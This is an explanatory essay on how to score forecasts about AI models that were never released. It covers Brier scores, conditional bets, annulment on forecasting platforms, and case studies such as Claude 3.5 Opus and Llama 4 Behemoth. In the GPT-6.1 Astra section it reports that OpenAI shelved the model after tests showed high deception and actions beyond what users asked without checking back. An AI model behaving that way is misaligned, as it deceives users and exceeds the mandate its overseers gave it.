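# How to score an AI forecast about a model that was never released

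## How a forecast loses the model it is about

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often concern a particular model, identified by a name that the developer has announced or the industry expects. A forecaster might predict that the next model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta will pass a certain test, lead a certain ranking or arrive by a certain month. But developers change their plans, so some models are never released and others come out under a different name or number. When that happens, the person scoring the forecast has no model by that name to test once the deadline passes.

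When the model in a forecast was never released, a scorer can leave the forecast out of the record, apply its wording literally, look at the best model available on the target date, test a similar model, or test the broader relationship the forecaster claimed. This choice can determine whether the forecast scores well or badly. The right choice depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted, and often on why the model never appeared.

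### Scores and conditions

Resolving a forecast means deciding which outcome to score it against. This is usually easy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company will release a model by the end of June, then on July 1 the company either has or has not done so, and the outcome is 1 or 0. A common way to grade the forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − o)². Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

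The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. So a forecaster who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from stating 80% and 0.20 from rounding up to 100%. This proof requires q and the outcome to concern the same event. If a scorer later tests a different model, stating q for the original event may not have been the forecaster's best choice.

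A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another, the condition, happens. In an invented example, a developer has announced Model N for this year. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that Model N, if it comes out, will pass a threshold on some benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by year's end. The chance that it comes out by then is 60%. By the end of the year, Model N may have come out and passed the threshold, come out and not passed it, or not come out at all.

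| By December 31 | Probability | Brier score of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Model N comes out and passes | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 0.04 |
| Model N comes out and falls short | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | 0.64 |
| Model N does not come out | 40% | depends on the reading |

The 80% applies only if Model N is released, so a forecaster who thought release almost impossible could give the same 80% without contradiction. The 60% chance of release is scored as a separate forecast and gets 0.36 if Model N is never released.

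Developers test their models before deciding whether to release them, and a disappointing result is one reason to hold a model back. Release is therefore evidence of quality, and the forecaster's 80% chance that Model N passes if released may partly reflect that evidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks Model N would have only a 20% chance of passing if the developer trained it and then withheld it. With a 60% chance of release, the chance that Model N is good enough to pass, released or not, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The forecaster can believe both the 80% and the 56%, because only the 80% is conditional on release.

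### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast is about release alone, such as "Model N will come out by December 31." If the date passes without a release, the forecast is wrong, and scoring it requires no interpretation. For example, Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its June 2024 launch post for that model, that it would release a larger sibling, Claude 3.5 Opus, "later this year." It did not, so the forecast was wrong.

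The situation is different when a forecast is conditional on release, as in "If Model N comes out by December 31, it will pass the threshold by then." If the model isn't released by that date, nobody observes the outcome the forecaster gave a probability for. The forecaster made no claim about what happens if the developer cancels, so forecasting platforms commonly annul the question in that case.

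The wording of some forecasts takes release for granted, such as "Model N will pass the threshold by December 31." These are harder to score because two people can write that sentence and mean different things. One might allow for cancellation and put the chance at 48%, while the other never considers cancellation and says 80%. If Model N is never released, the sentence is literally false, but we still don't know whether the forecaster was predicting a release at all.

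Some forecasts use a placeholder name, an invented name for a level of ability at a date, as the scenario *AI 2027* does with "Agent-1." For example, a forecast might read, "By December 31 a developer will have an Agent-1, a model that can pass the threshold." No company was going to sell a product by that name, so the lack of one isn't evidence for or against the forecast. The scorer has to find out whether any model reached the level described.

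Real forecasts mix these kinds. In 2024, "GPT-5" was both the name of an expected OpenAI product and shorthand for whatever big step would follow GPT-4. A reader of a forecast from that year often cannot tell which the forecaster meant, and the forecaster may not have known either.

### Claude 3.5 Opus, quietly dropped

Anthropic sells its Claude models in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest. In June 2024 it promised a 3.5 Haiku and a 3.5 Opus. On October 8 the company's documentation still listed 3.5 Opus as coming later that year, but by October 22 the same page no longer mentioned it. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found the change by comparing the live page with an archived copy (Willison 2024, *Wayback Machine*), and guessed that Anthropic had cancelled the model or postponed it indefinitely.

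Anthropic did not confirm that. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that as far as he knew, Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he gave no date, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. A spokesperson attributed the deletion to marketing, saying the company wanted to show only models that were available and benchmarked, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*.

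The same report gives the first account of what went wrong, relying on two anonymous sources familiar with the matter. They described difficulties in developing the model. One said that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older Opus, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and running costs.

A month later, *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a rival account. It said that the finished model "performed well." According to the article, Anthropic used the model internally to produce training data and help grade answers for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and didn't release it because selling the cheaper Sonnet made more economic sense. The article named no source for this account.

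Amodei later contradicted at least part of Patel and colleagues' account. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that no "larger or more expensive model" had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a rejection of the Opus story. But the denial may cover only the version of Sonnet released in June 2024, because Amodei dated the training to nine to twelve months before the essay, which fits that version. Patel and colleagues were writing about the upgraded version released that October.

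The record makes it hard to score a forecast that Claude 3.5 Opus, if released, would beat its rivals. The SemiAnalysis account suggests the forecast was sound, while the Bloomberg account makes it look doubtful. Both describe the model as trained and working, but Anthropic published no scores for it, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024), a software vendor's page with a later update, still listed the model as unreleased on July 4, 2026. If the forecast specified release in 2024, its condition failed at the end of that year, but if it gave no date, it is technically still open.

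### Llama 4 Behemoth, announced and then held back

Meta went further than Anthropic by showing its model to the public before withholding it. On April 5, 2025, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with Maverick's 400 billion. Meta had already used Behemoth as a "teacher" whose outputs helped train Maverick, and it published some of Behemoth's benchmark scores. Meta said it was holding Behemoth back because the model was "still training."

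In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to launch Behemoth in April, at its first conference for Llama developers, then delayed it to June, and then to the fall or later. People familiar with the project said that engineers were struggling to improve meaningfully on earlier versions, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. These sources are again unnamed, and the dates also came from them. Meta "has never publicly committed to a date," Nusca (2025) noted in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, so a forecaster who counted on a June release was relying on leaks.

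The New York Times then reported, also from unnamed sources, that training had finished after all. The report said Meta had delayed the release because the model did poorly in internal tests, and that testing stopped once the company set up its new Superintelligence Lab. BusinessGhana, summarizing the report, quoted a Meta spokesperson who would not discuss Behemoth but said, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically."

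The official reason in April was that the model was unfinished, and the leaked reason later was that it was finished but weak. Both can be true, since they describe different months. But a late model could still confirm the forecast, while one that its developer had tested and found weak probably would not have.

Meta has not released Behemoth, as far as the public record shows. In April 2026, Codersera's *Why Llama 4 Is a Disaster*, a blog post and not strong evidence, described the model as unreleased and without a timeline. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* supports that description, because it started a new family of models under a new name that same month. Meta could still release Behemoth, but a forecaster should not plan on it.

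### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved after safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month, and the company was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the October launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

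Unlike the cancellations of Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth, this one came with a reason from a named official. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

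Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra lacked ability. Gangwar, following the Journal, wrote that people had expected it to improve a good deal on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance of passing a coding threshold could reasonably feel unlucky. The reported reason for not releasing it barely bears on a forecast of high performance, whereas the reported reason for not releasing Behemoth counts against one. OpenAI's reason would count heavily if the forecast had been about honesty or obedience to instructions.

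Model names can also make a forecast hard to score. By the end of September, three released models might have fit a forecast about "GPT-6". No released model fit a forecast about "GPT-6.1 Astra", and waiting is unlikely to help because OpenAI said it would not release that model.

### The model expected as GPT-5

Sometimes a model is released, but under a different name than people expected. During 2024, OpenAI was training a large model that it called Orion internally. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that press reports described Orion as the intended successor to GPT-4. Many observers assumed that it would be released as GPT-5, but OpenAI had not publicly committed to that name.

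By November 2024, Orion had missed OpenAI's performance targets, according to two anonymous sources in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. They said it had done badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data and was so far a smaller improvement over OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then said publicly that the company would not release GPT-5 that year.

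According to The Decoder, Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 first and GPT-5 later in the year. He said GPT-5 would depart from the traditional design of a language model, and that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had been calling Orion. GPT-4.5 came out that month, and GPT-5 followed in August.

Altman did not attribute the lower number to performance. The lower number could plausibly be connected to the disappointing results that the anonymous sources described, but this is an inference.

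Suppose a forecaster wrote in mid-2024 that "GPT-5, if released by the end of 2025, will pass the threshold." The condition was met, since a product called GPT-5 was released by the deadline and anyone could test it. But if the forecaster meant the large model then in training, which was released as GPT-4.5, a scorer who tests GPT-5 is testing the wrong system. The scorer must decide whether the forecast is about the model released as GPT-5 or the one the forecaster had in mind.

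Developers know that their model names are unreliable. When Amodei was asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether Claude 4 would ever come out, he declined to commit to any naming scheme, because a new type of model might make Anthropic restart its numbering. Anthropic also gave its upgraded model of October 2024 the same name as the one it had released in June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei conceded that the upgrade should have had a better name. A forecast about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" from that summer could therefore be scored against either of two released models, which have different scores.

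## Leaving the forecast unscored

If a forecaster predicts how well Model N will do once it comes out, and the developer never releases it, the scorer can leave the forecast unscored. The forecast stays on file but counts neither for nor against the forecaster. There is a good argument for doing this, even though it may look lenient. The argument is almost a century old and starts from the way people settle bets.

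### A bet that is off if the condition fails

Bruno de Finetti was an Italian mathematician who treated a probability as one person's degree of belief, shown by the bets that person would accept. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, translates part of a typescript from September 1928 in which de Finetti imagines someone betting "if I throw a coin, it will show head" and then not throwing it. That person cannot claim to have won. In lectures at Trieste a few years later, de Finetti used the example of a football match in which both bettors agree that a draw voids the bet, so they are betting on whether team A will win if either team does.

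De Finetti wanted to separate this kind of statement from the "if" of formal logic, which makes a statement true whenever its condition is false. If the developer cancels Model N, "if Model N comes out, it will pass" and "if Model N comes out, it will fail" are then both true, but nobody would pay out bets on both. De Finetti therefore gave conditional statements a third value besides true and false, which he called "insignificant" in 1928 and "indeterminate" in the Trieste lectures.

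De Finetti's *Foresight* (1992), the English translation of a Paris lecture published in 1937, uses the called-off bet to derive the formula for conditional probability. Its main assumption is coherence, meaning that nobody should accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Model N shows how this works. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell three kinds of ticket. A release ticket pays $1 if Model N comes out, and the forecaster prices it at 60 cents. A refundable ticket costs 80 cents, pays $1 if Model N comes out and passes, and returns the 80 cents if Model N never comes out. A joint ticket pays $1 if Model N comes out and passes, with no refund. Coherence fixes the price of the joint ticket at 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 cents. If the forecaster prices it at 40 cents instead, a bookmaker can buy one, sell the forecaster a refundable ticket, and also sell the forecaster four-fifths of a release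 ticket for 48 cents. The forecaster's gains and losses, in cents, are then:

| By December 31 | Refundable ticket | Four-fifths of a release ticket | Joint ticket sold at 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model N comes out and passes | +20 | +32 | −60 | −8 |
| Model N comes out and falls short | −80 | +32 | +40 | −8 |
| Model N does not come out | 0 | −48 | +40 | −8 |

The forecaster loses 8 cents whatever happens. If the joint ticket costs more than 48 cents, the bookmaker can reverse the trades and again profit for certain.

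The 80% is therefore like a price of 80 cents for a ticket that is refunded if the developer cancels Model N. Without the refund, the ticket would be worth only 48 cents. A scorer who marks the 80% wrong because Model N was canceled is withholding the refund the forecaster was owed.

### Why the forecaster should still say 80%

Voiding works the same way with Brier scores. Let c be the chance of release, q the forecaster's belief that Model N will pass if it comes out, and p the probability the forecaster states. A void forecast adds no penalty, so the expected penalty is

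c × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] + (1 − c) × 0,

which rearranges to c × [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²]. The chance of release multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the size of the penalty but not the value of p that makes it smallest. As long as release is possible at all, the best p is q. The score is still proper.

For Model N, q is 80%. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible answers, first with the 60% chance of release and then with a 5% chance.

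| Stated probability | Release 60% likely | Release 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.157 | 0.013 |
| 56% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| 80% | 0.096 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0.120 | 0.010 |

The honest answer wins in both columns.

The incentive to forecast honestly weakens as release becomes less likely. Exaggerating an 80% forecast to 100% worsens the expected score by 0.024 when release is 60% likely, but by only 0.002 when it is 5% likely. A forecaster who enjoys attention may accept such a small penalty to make a bold claim.

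Voiding also means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 80% chance that Model N passes if released, not the 56% chance that it is good enough to pass, released or not. The 80% suits a customer who wants to know how good the product will be. Someone trying to judge the developer's research would rather have the 56%, which honest conditional forecasts don't provide.

### Ambiguous and Annulled on Metaculus

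Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has two labels for questions it leaves unscored. It marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but "a key assumption of the question was overturned." Until April 2023, it used Ambiguous for both.

The right label for a forecast about Claude 3.5 Opus depends on the question. If the question was whether the model would beat its rivals if released in 2024, it should be annulled, because Anthropic did not release the model that year. If the question was whether the finished model was better than its rivals, the right label is probably Ambiguous, because outsiders have only conflicting press accounts and no scores.

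Metaculus also has a format for conditional forecasts called the conditional pair. It joins two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" and a "child," and forecasters give the probability of the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. In Metaculus's example, the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed a dry day, just as de Finetti's bet is called off when its condition fails. It scores the other forecast when tomorrow's weather is known.

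For Model N, the parent question would be whether the model is released by December 31, and the child question would be whether it passes the threshold by then. If the developer cancels the release, Metaculus would not score the 80% forecast. It would still score the other branch, the chance that Model N passes if it isn't released, but every sensible forecaster will have put that near zero.

A plain question such as "Will Model N pass the threshold by December 31?" is less straightforward. Metaculus accepts that many questions rest on unstated assumptions, and it lists "subverted assumptions" among its reasons for annulment. But it also says it follows the written text whenever possible, and the text of this question suggests No, so a forecaster who assumed the model would be released can't count on an annulment. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers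 to say in advance how such cases will be handled. This sentence would be enough: "If the developer has not released Model N by December 31, this question will be annulled."

The platform argues for leaving questions unscored mainly on grounds of fairness. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and points out that when two careful readers reasonably understand a question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. On the plain question about Model N, two forecasters with identical beliefs can answer 48% and 80%, depending on whether they read it as including the chance of cancellation. If the developer cancels and the scorer records a failure, they get 0.23 and 0.64.

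### When the condition is an excuse

Forecasters might use voiding to escape their mistakes. The best-known evidence on this comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from political experts for some twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts made 28,000 predictions and were often only slightly more accurate than chance.

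Tetlock also recorded what the experts said when they were wrong. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defenses. One is that the test of the forecast was flawed, for example because the conditions the expert had assumed never came about. Other experts blamed an unlikely outside shock, or said that they had nearly been right or would be right later. Some blamed bad luck or an unpredictable world, and some argued that they had made the right mistake. A forecaster whose favorite model was never released could use most of these defenses.

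The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, relied most on these defenses. He contrasted them with foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. Tetlock compared how much each group changed its views after an outcome with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Hedgehogs made 19% of the required change when their forecasts were wrong and 80% when they were right, while foxes made 59% and 60%.

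By these figures, if a failed forecast should cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical hedgehog would drop only to about 72%, and a typical fox to about 56%. The foxes fell short by about the same amount whether the news was good or bad. The hedgehogs learned a great deal from their successes and very little from their failures, as one would expect of people who explain their failures away.

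These percentages cover all the defenses together, so they don't show how much harm the unmet-condition defense did alone. Tetlock didn't assume that every defense was dishonest, and sometimes the condition really did fail. LeCompte reports that both groups disputed about equally often whether events had confirmed or refuted a forecast, so allowing for these disputes did not help the hedgehogs catch up in accuracy.

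For AI forecasts, the evidence is strongest against conditions added after the result is known. "If released by December 31" is a condition that anyone can check, and the forecaster wrote it down before knowing the answer. A forecaster might instead wait until Model N comes out and falls short, then explain that the prediction was about the full-sized version, not the cheaper one the developer shipped. That may be true, but the forecaster would hardly have asked to void the forecast if the cheaper version had passed.

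Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a similar policy. The forecasting site can void a question when there is serious doubt about the outcome. But it does not let forecasters withdraw or delete their own forecasts, because some would do so when they expected a bad score.

### The case against N/A

On the prediction market site Manifold, users create their own markets and usually decide how to resolve them. One option is N/A, which reverses every trade. In dreev's post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a Manifold user argues that N/A should be a last resort because it throws away people's work and cancels the profits of traders who correctly predicted a price movement and then sold. Traders who expect N/A also have less reason to do careful work.

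The more serious objection is that N/A makes cheating easy. Dreev imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins a fortune. If they don't, the creator starts a debate about whether "aliens" had to be extraterrestrial, then proposes refunding everyone as the fair solution.

Voiding only some of the failures still makes the scoring rule improper. Suppose Model N is released and a forecaster believes it has an 80% chance of passing. The scorer always counts a pass, but gives in to complaints and voids half of the failures. The expected penalty for a forecast of p is then 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.1p², which is lowest when p is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, so a forecaster who knows the scorer's habits does best to report 89% instead of 80%. Dreev's rule of thumb, that N/A may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity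 was no more likely to arise under one outcome than another, guards against this.

Dreev also describes a market that goes wrong without any cheating. Someone asks whether they would be happy with Apple's VR headset, and promises to resolve the market N/A if they decide not to buy it. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% has little reason to push the price down that far, so the price ends up too high. If the trader is right and the low price puts the buyer off, the market resolves N/A and the trader earns nothing. If the buyer goes ahead anyway and likes the headset, the trader loses money.

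The same would happen if a developer used a public forecast to decide whether to release a model. The proof in the earlier section on honest reporting assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the chance of release. The reported reasons for holding back Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and GPT-6.1 Astra concern the companies' own tests and costs, so this probably wasn't a problem for those models.

As an alternative, dreev suggests resolving unclear markets to a probability, for example by counting a partial success as 75% yes. This works when there is a partial success to judge, but it would be hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Dreev also considers resolving a market about a headset that was never bought to the market's final price, and admits that traders could then manipulate that price. Even without manipulation, people forecasting Model N would be predicting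 each other's opinions.

Dreev makes an exception for markets whose rules specify in advance when N/A applies, and several commenters argue for the same exception. One calls N/A essential for conditional markets. Another uses it to exclude unlikely events that would interfere with the question they want to ask. The argument that N/A should be a last resort is therefore mainly about voiding a market without such a rule, and it hardly applies to a forecast with a written "if released" condition.

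The commenters disagreed more sharply about Forte, a racehorse that was due to run in the 2023 Kentucky Derby but was withdrawn that morning. A user called travis thought a market on whether Forte would win should resolve N/A, because most people would have assumed that the horse would run. A user called Primer thought it should clearly resolve NO. Travis replied that bookmakers normally void bets on a withdrawn horse because their customers want to bet on which horse is fastest, but conceded that a market created far in advance is about whether the horse will both start and win.

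That distinction also applies well to forecasts that mention a model without saying "if released." The closer the forecast was to the expected launch, the stronger the case for voiding it. A week before an announced launch, most people would take release for granted, but eighteen months earlier, when the model may be little more than a name in a leak, a large part of any forecast about it is whether it will come out.

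### When the missing models are the weak ones

A forecaster's record is an average over many forecasts, and voiding some of them can distort that average even if every forecast in it is honest, because developers don't shelve models at random. If they mostly shelve weak models, the forecasts that get scored are mostly about strong ones, which favors optimistic forecasters.

Suppose ten developers each plan to release one model this year. An optimist gives each model a 90% chance of passing a threshold if it is released, and a cautious forecaster gives each a 60% chance. Six of the models are strong enough to pass and four are too weak. The developers release five of the strong models and one weak one, and shelve the rest.

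| Models | Number | Optimist's Brier score for each | Cautious forecaster's Brier score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, released | 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Weak, released | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Strong, shelved | 1 | void (would be 0.01) | void (would be 0.16) |
| Weak, shelved | 3 | void (would be 0.81) | void (would be 0.36) |
| Average over the six released | | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Average over all ten | | 0.33 | 0.24 |

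The optimist wins on the six scored forecasts and would lose clearly on all ten.

Whether this is unfair depends on what people use the record for. The forecasts were about released models, and five of the six released models (83%) passed. The optimist's 90% was closer to that than the cautious forecaster's 60%, so the optimist deserved to win on the question as written. But many people read such a record to find out who understands AI progress. The developers built ten models and six were good enough, which matches the cautious forecaster's 60%. The scores don't show whether the optimist understood that companies hold back weak models or just thought too highly of the companies.

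In the extreme case, developers withhold every model that would fall short, so the conditional question can resolve only as Yes or Annulled. Metaculus warns question writers about questions that can't realistically resolve as No, because they are biased and create bad incentives. Here the bias would come from developers withholding models, even though the question would look well written.

Comparing forecasters with each other does not solve the problem. Good Judgment Open ranks people by how far their Brier scores fall above or below the median score of the crowd. If most of the crowd said 60% in this example, the optimist would beat the crowd by 0.05 per forecast on the six released models, but would trail it by 0.09 on all ten. (The site adds the squared gaps for yes and for no, which doubles these figures but leaves the order the same.)

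The bias can also run the other way. A developer may shelve a strong model because it costs too much to run, which is one account of what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus. Suppose the ten developors had shelved four of the strong models because of cost and released the other two along with all four weak ones. The optimist would then average 0.54 and the cautious forecaster 0.29, so the optimist would look even worse than on all ten models.

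Safety problems may have a similar effect, because a model that works well without human help also has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to improve on its predecessor, may be an example. If developers often shelve such models, leaving the forecasts unscored excludes some of the most likely successes for forecasts of high ability and the most likely failures for forecasts that models will be honest and obedient. A forecaster who makes both kinds of forecast can then look worse than they should on ability and better than they should on behavior.

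If a developer shelves a model for a reason unrelated to how it would have scored, such as a construction delay that left the developer short of computers, voiding the forecast adds no bias but leaves fewer scored forecasts. In the long run, the cautious forecaster in the example would lead by an average of 0.09 per forecast, but the gap on any one forecast is either 0.15 in the optimist's favor or 0.45 in the cautious forecaster's favor. It would take about 43 scored forecasts for the lead to reach twice its standard error. If four in ten models are shelved, each forecaster would have to make about 72 forecasts to get that many scored.

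Forecasters can also choose their conditions. Someone who attaches bold predictions to models that will probably never be released can go years without a bad score. The simplest protection is to ask for a probability of release with every conditional forecast and to score that probability whether or not the model is released. Someone who keeps giving high odds to models that never arrive will then get a worse score on their release forecasts, though this does not correct the average score for the conditional forecasts.

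It also helps to publish how many forecasts the scorer voided and to check whether those forecasts could have changed the ranking. In the ten-model example, the cautious forecaster overtakes the optimist if at least two of the four shelved models would have failed. A scorer who knows only that the models never came out cannot tell whether that is likely. If the developers had reported poor test results for three of them, there would be little reason to trust the optimist's lead.

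## Scoring the words as written

Leaving forecasts unscored creates gaps in a forecaster's record, which a scorer can avoid by taking the wording literally. Suppose the forecast is "Model N will pass the threshold by December 31" and the developer cancels Model N. The forecast resolves No because the model did not pass the threshold by that date, just as it would if Model N had been released and fallen short.

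Defaulting to No when a model is never released works only for forecasts that take release for granted and for questions whose published rules count no release as No. If the forecaster wrote "if Model N is released," a scorer who marks the forecast wrong after a cancellation is ignoring those words. Read literally, the forecast is void because its condition was never met.

### The case for sticking to the text

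Everyone who made or read the forecast could see the same words. A scorer who sticks to them doesn't have to guess what the forecaster was thinking, and nobody can propose a convenient interpretation after seeing the result.

The scorer also needs very little information. Anyone can check whether Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, though outsiders may never learn why the company withheld it. The scorer can therefore always resolve the question as Yes or No once the deadline passes, and add the forecast to the record.

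Literal scoring also keeps shelved models in that record. In the earlier example of ten models, voiding removed four, including three of the four weak ones, while a default to No counts all ten. But the strong model that its developer shelved then counts as a failure, so the record measures how well forecasters predicted what companies would ship, which may differ from what those companies could build.

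### The present king of France

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to treat claims about things that don't exist. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell broke the sentence "the present king of France is bald" into three claims: there is at least one present king of France, there is at most one, and whoever is king is bald. France was a republic, so the first claim is false, which makes the whole sentence false. Treated the same way, "Model N will pass" includes the claim that there will be a released Model N, so the forecast is false if the release is cancelled.

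P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950), using the example "The king of France is wise." He argued that someone who heard this sentence would point out that France has no king rather than reply "that's false." The speaker takes the king's existence for granted, and without a king the question of truth or falsity doesn't arise. A scorer who agrees with Strawson will void the forecast about Model N.

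Russell replied to Strawson in 1957 with an imaginary country that bars people from public office if they think it false that the ruler of the universe is wise. An atheist could stay eligible by following Strawson and saying that the statement is neither true nor false, but Russell thought people would find that atheist rather shifty. They might think the same of a forecaster who got attention for a bold claim about Model N and later said that the claim had never been true or false.

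Strawson later accepted that what a statement is about can affect whether we call it false. If someone says that the king of France visited an exhibition yesterday, and the conversation is about the exhibition, it is natural to call the statement false. This distinction helps with scoring some forecasts. "Anthropic will retake the lead with Claude 3.5 Opus" is about Anthropic, so it is fair to call it false if the model never appears. "Claude 3.5 Opus will beat its rivals" is about the model, so the case for voiding it is stronger.

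Russell also noticed an ambiguity that complicates literal scoring. "The present king of France is not bald" can mean that France has a king with hair, which is false, or that France does not have a bald king, which is true. Suppose a skeptic writes, "Model N will not pass the threshold by December 31." A scorer can't tell from the words alone which of two claims the skeptic meant. One is that Model N will come out and fall short, which has a probability of 12% and is wrong if the model is cancelled. The other is only that no released Model N will have passed by then, which has a probability of 52% and is right if the model is cancelled.

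### From 80% to 48%

A default to No changes the event that forecasters are estimating. Someone who gives Model N a 60% chance of release and an 80% chance of passing if released would now forecast 48%, the chance that it is released and passes.

The Brier score is still proper, but for this second event. The table compares the two answers under a default to No.

| Stated probability | Model N comes out and passes (48% likely) | Anything else (52% likely) | Expected score |
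|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.352 |

Under this rule, a forecaster who still believes the 80% should therefore say 48%. The expected score for that forecast is about the same as for always answering 50%, because the question is now nearly a coin toss. Most of the uncertainty now concerns the release. If the question resolves No, there is a 77% chance (40 out of 52) that this is because the model wasn't released, rather than because it was released and proved too weak.

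Scoring the words as written is fair if the scorer published the rule before anyone made a forecast. Forecasters could see that a cancellation would count as No, multiply the two probabilities and answer 48%. Someone who answered 80% anyway must have thought the release nearly certain or skipped the rules. If the developer then cancels, a penalty of 0.64 is reasonable for a poor estimate of the event in the question.

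It is unfair to apply the same rule afterward to someone who meant their forecast to be conditional on release. That forecaster scores 0.64 instead of the 0.23 they would have received for 48%, and the difference has nothing to do with their judgment of Model N. They may also be penalized twice for one cancellation, because their separate 60% forecast of release has already received a penalty of 0.36.

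An unclear rule can distort a forecast even before the deadline. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the scorer will count a cancellation as No, and that the scorer will otherwise void the forecast. The expected penalty for stating p is 0.48(1 − p)² + (0.12 + 0.25 × 0.40)p², which is lowest when p is 0.48/0.70, or about 69%. That answer depends partly on a guess about the scorer, so it is of little use to a reader who wants to know about Model N.

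Readers who want the conditional probability from a question that defaults to No can also ask for the chance of release and divide the forecast by it. A forecast of 48% and a 60% chance of release give 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%. This works less well for models that will probably never be released. If the chance of release is 5% and the chance of release and a pass is 4%, the result is again 80%, but an error of one percentage point in the 4% would change it to 60% or 100%.

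### Two questions with a built-in answer

A question about a release date can be scored even if the model is never released. Metaculus' *When will Claude 3.5 Opus be released?* (2024) opened on August 21, 2024, closed on January 1, 2025 and attracted 29 forecasters. They spread their probabilities over possible dates, and anything after January 1 counted as "above upper bound." The crowd gave that outcome 81.5%, and the question resolved that way. As a yes-or-no forecast, 81.5% would earn a Brier score of 0.03, though Metaculus scores date questions by a different formula.

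The question had the same answer whether Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus or canceled it, so nobody had to decide which had happened. Literal scoring works best here because the question was only about the model's release, not its quality.

A market on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events with cryptocurrency, is much closer to the example of Model N. It concerned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that a data leak revealed in March 2026. Traders bet on how the first Mythos model would score on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. According to the rules on Struct's *Claude Mythos*, a page that tracks the market, the market uses the model's score at noon Eastern time on the day after it first appears on the leaderboard.

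If no qualifying release occurs by the end of 2026, the market resolves No at every score. It also resolves No if the leaderboard is down when the score is needed and stays down through the seventh day after the model's first appearance. A trader who buys Yes is betting on a release, a high score and, to a small extent, the leaderboard being online. But Polymarket stated these conditions in the rules, so traders could account for them in the price they paid.

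### What counted as "Claude 5"

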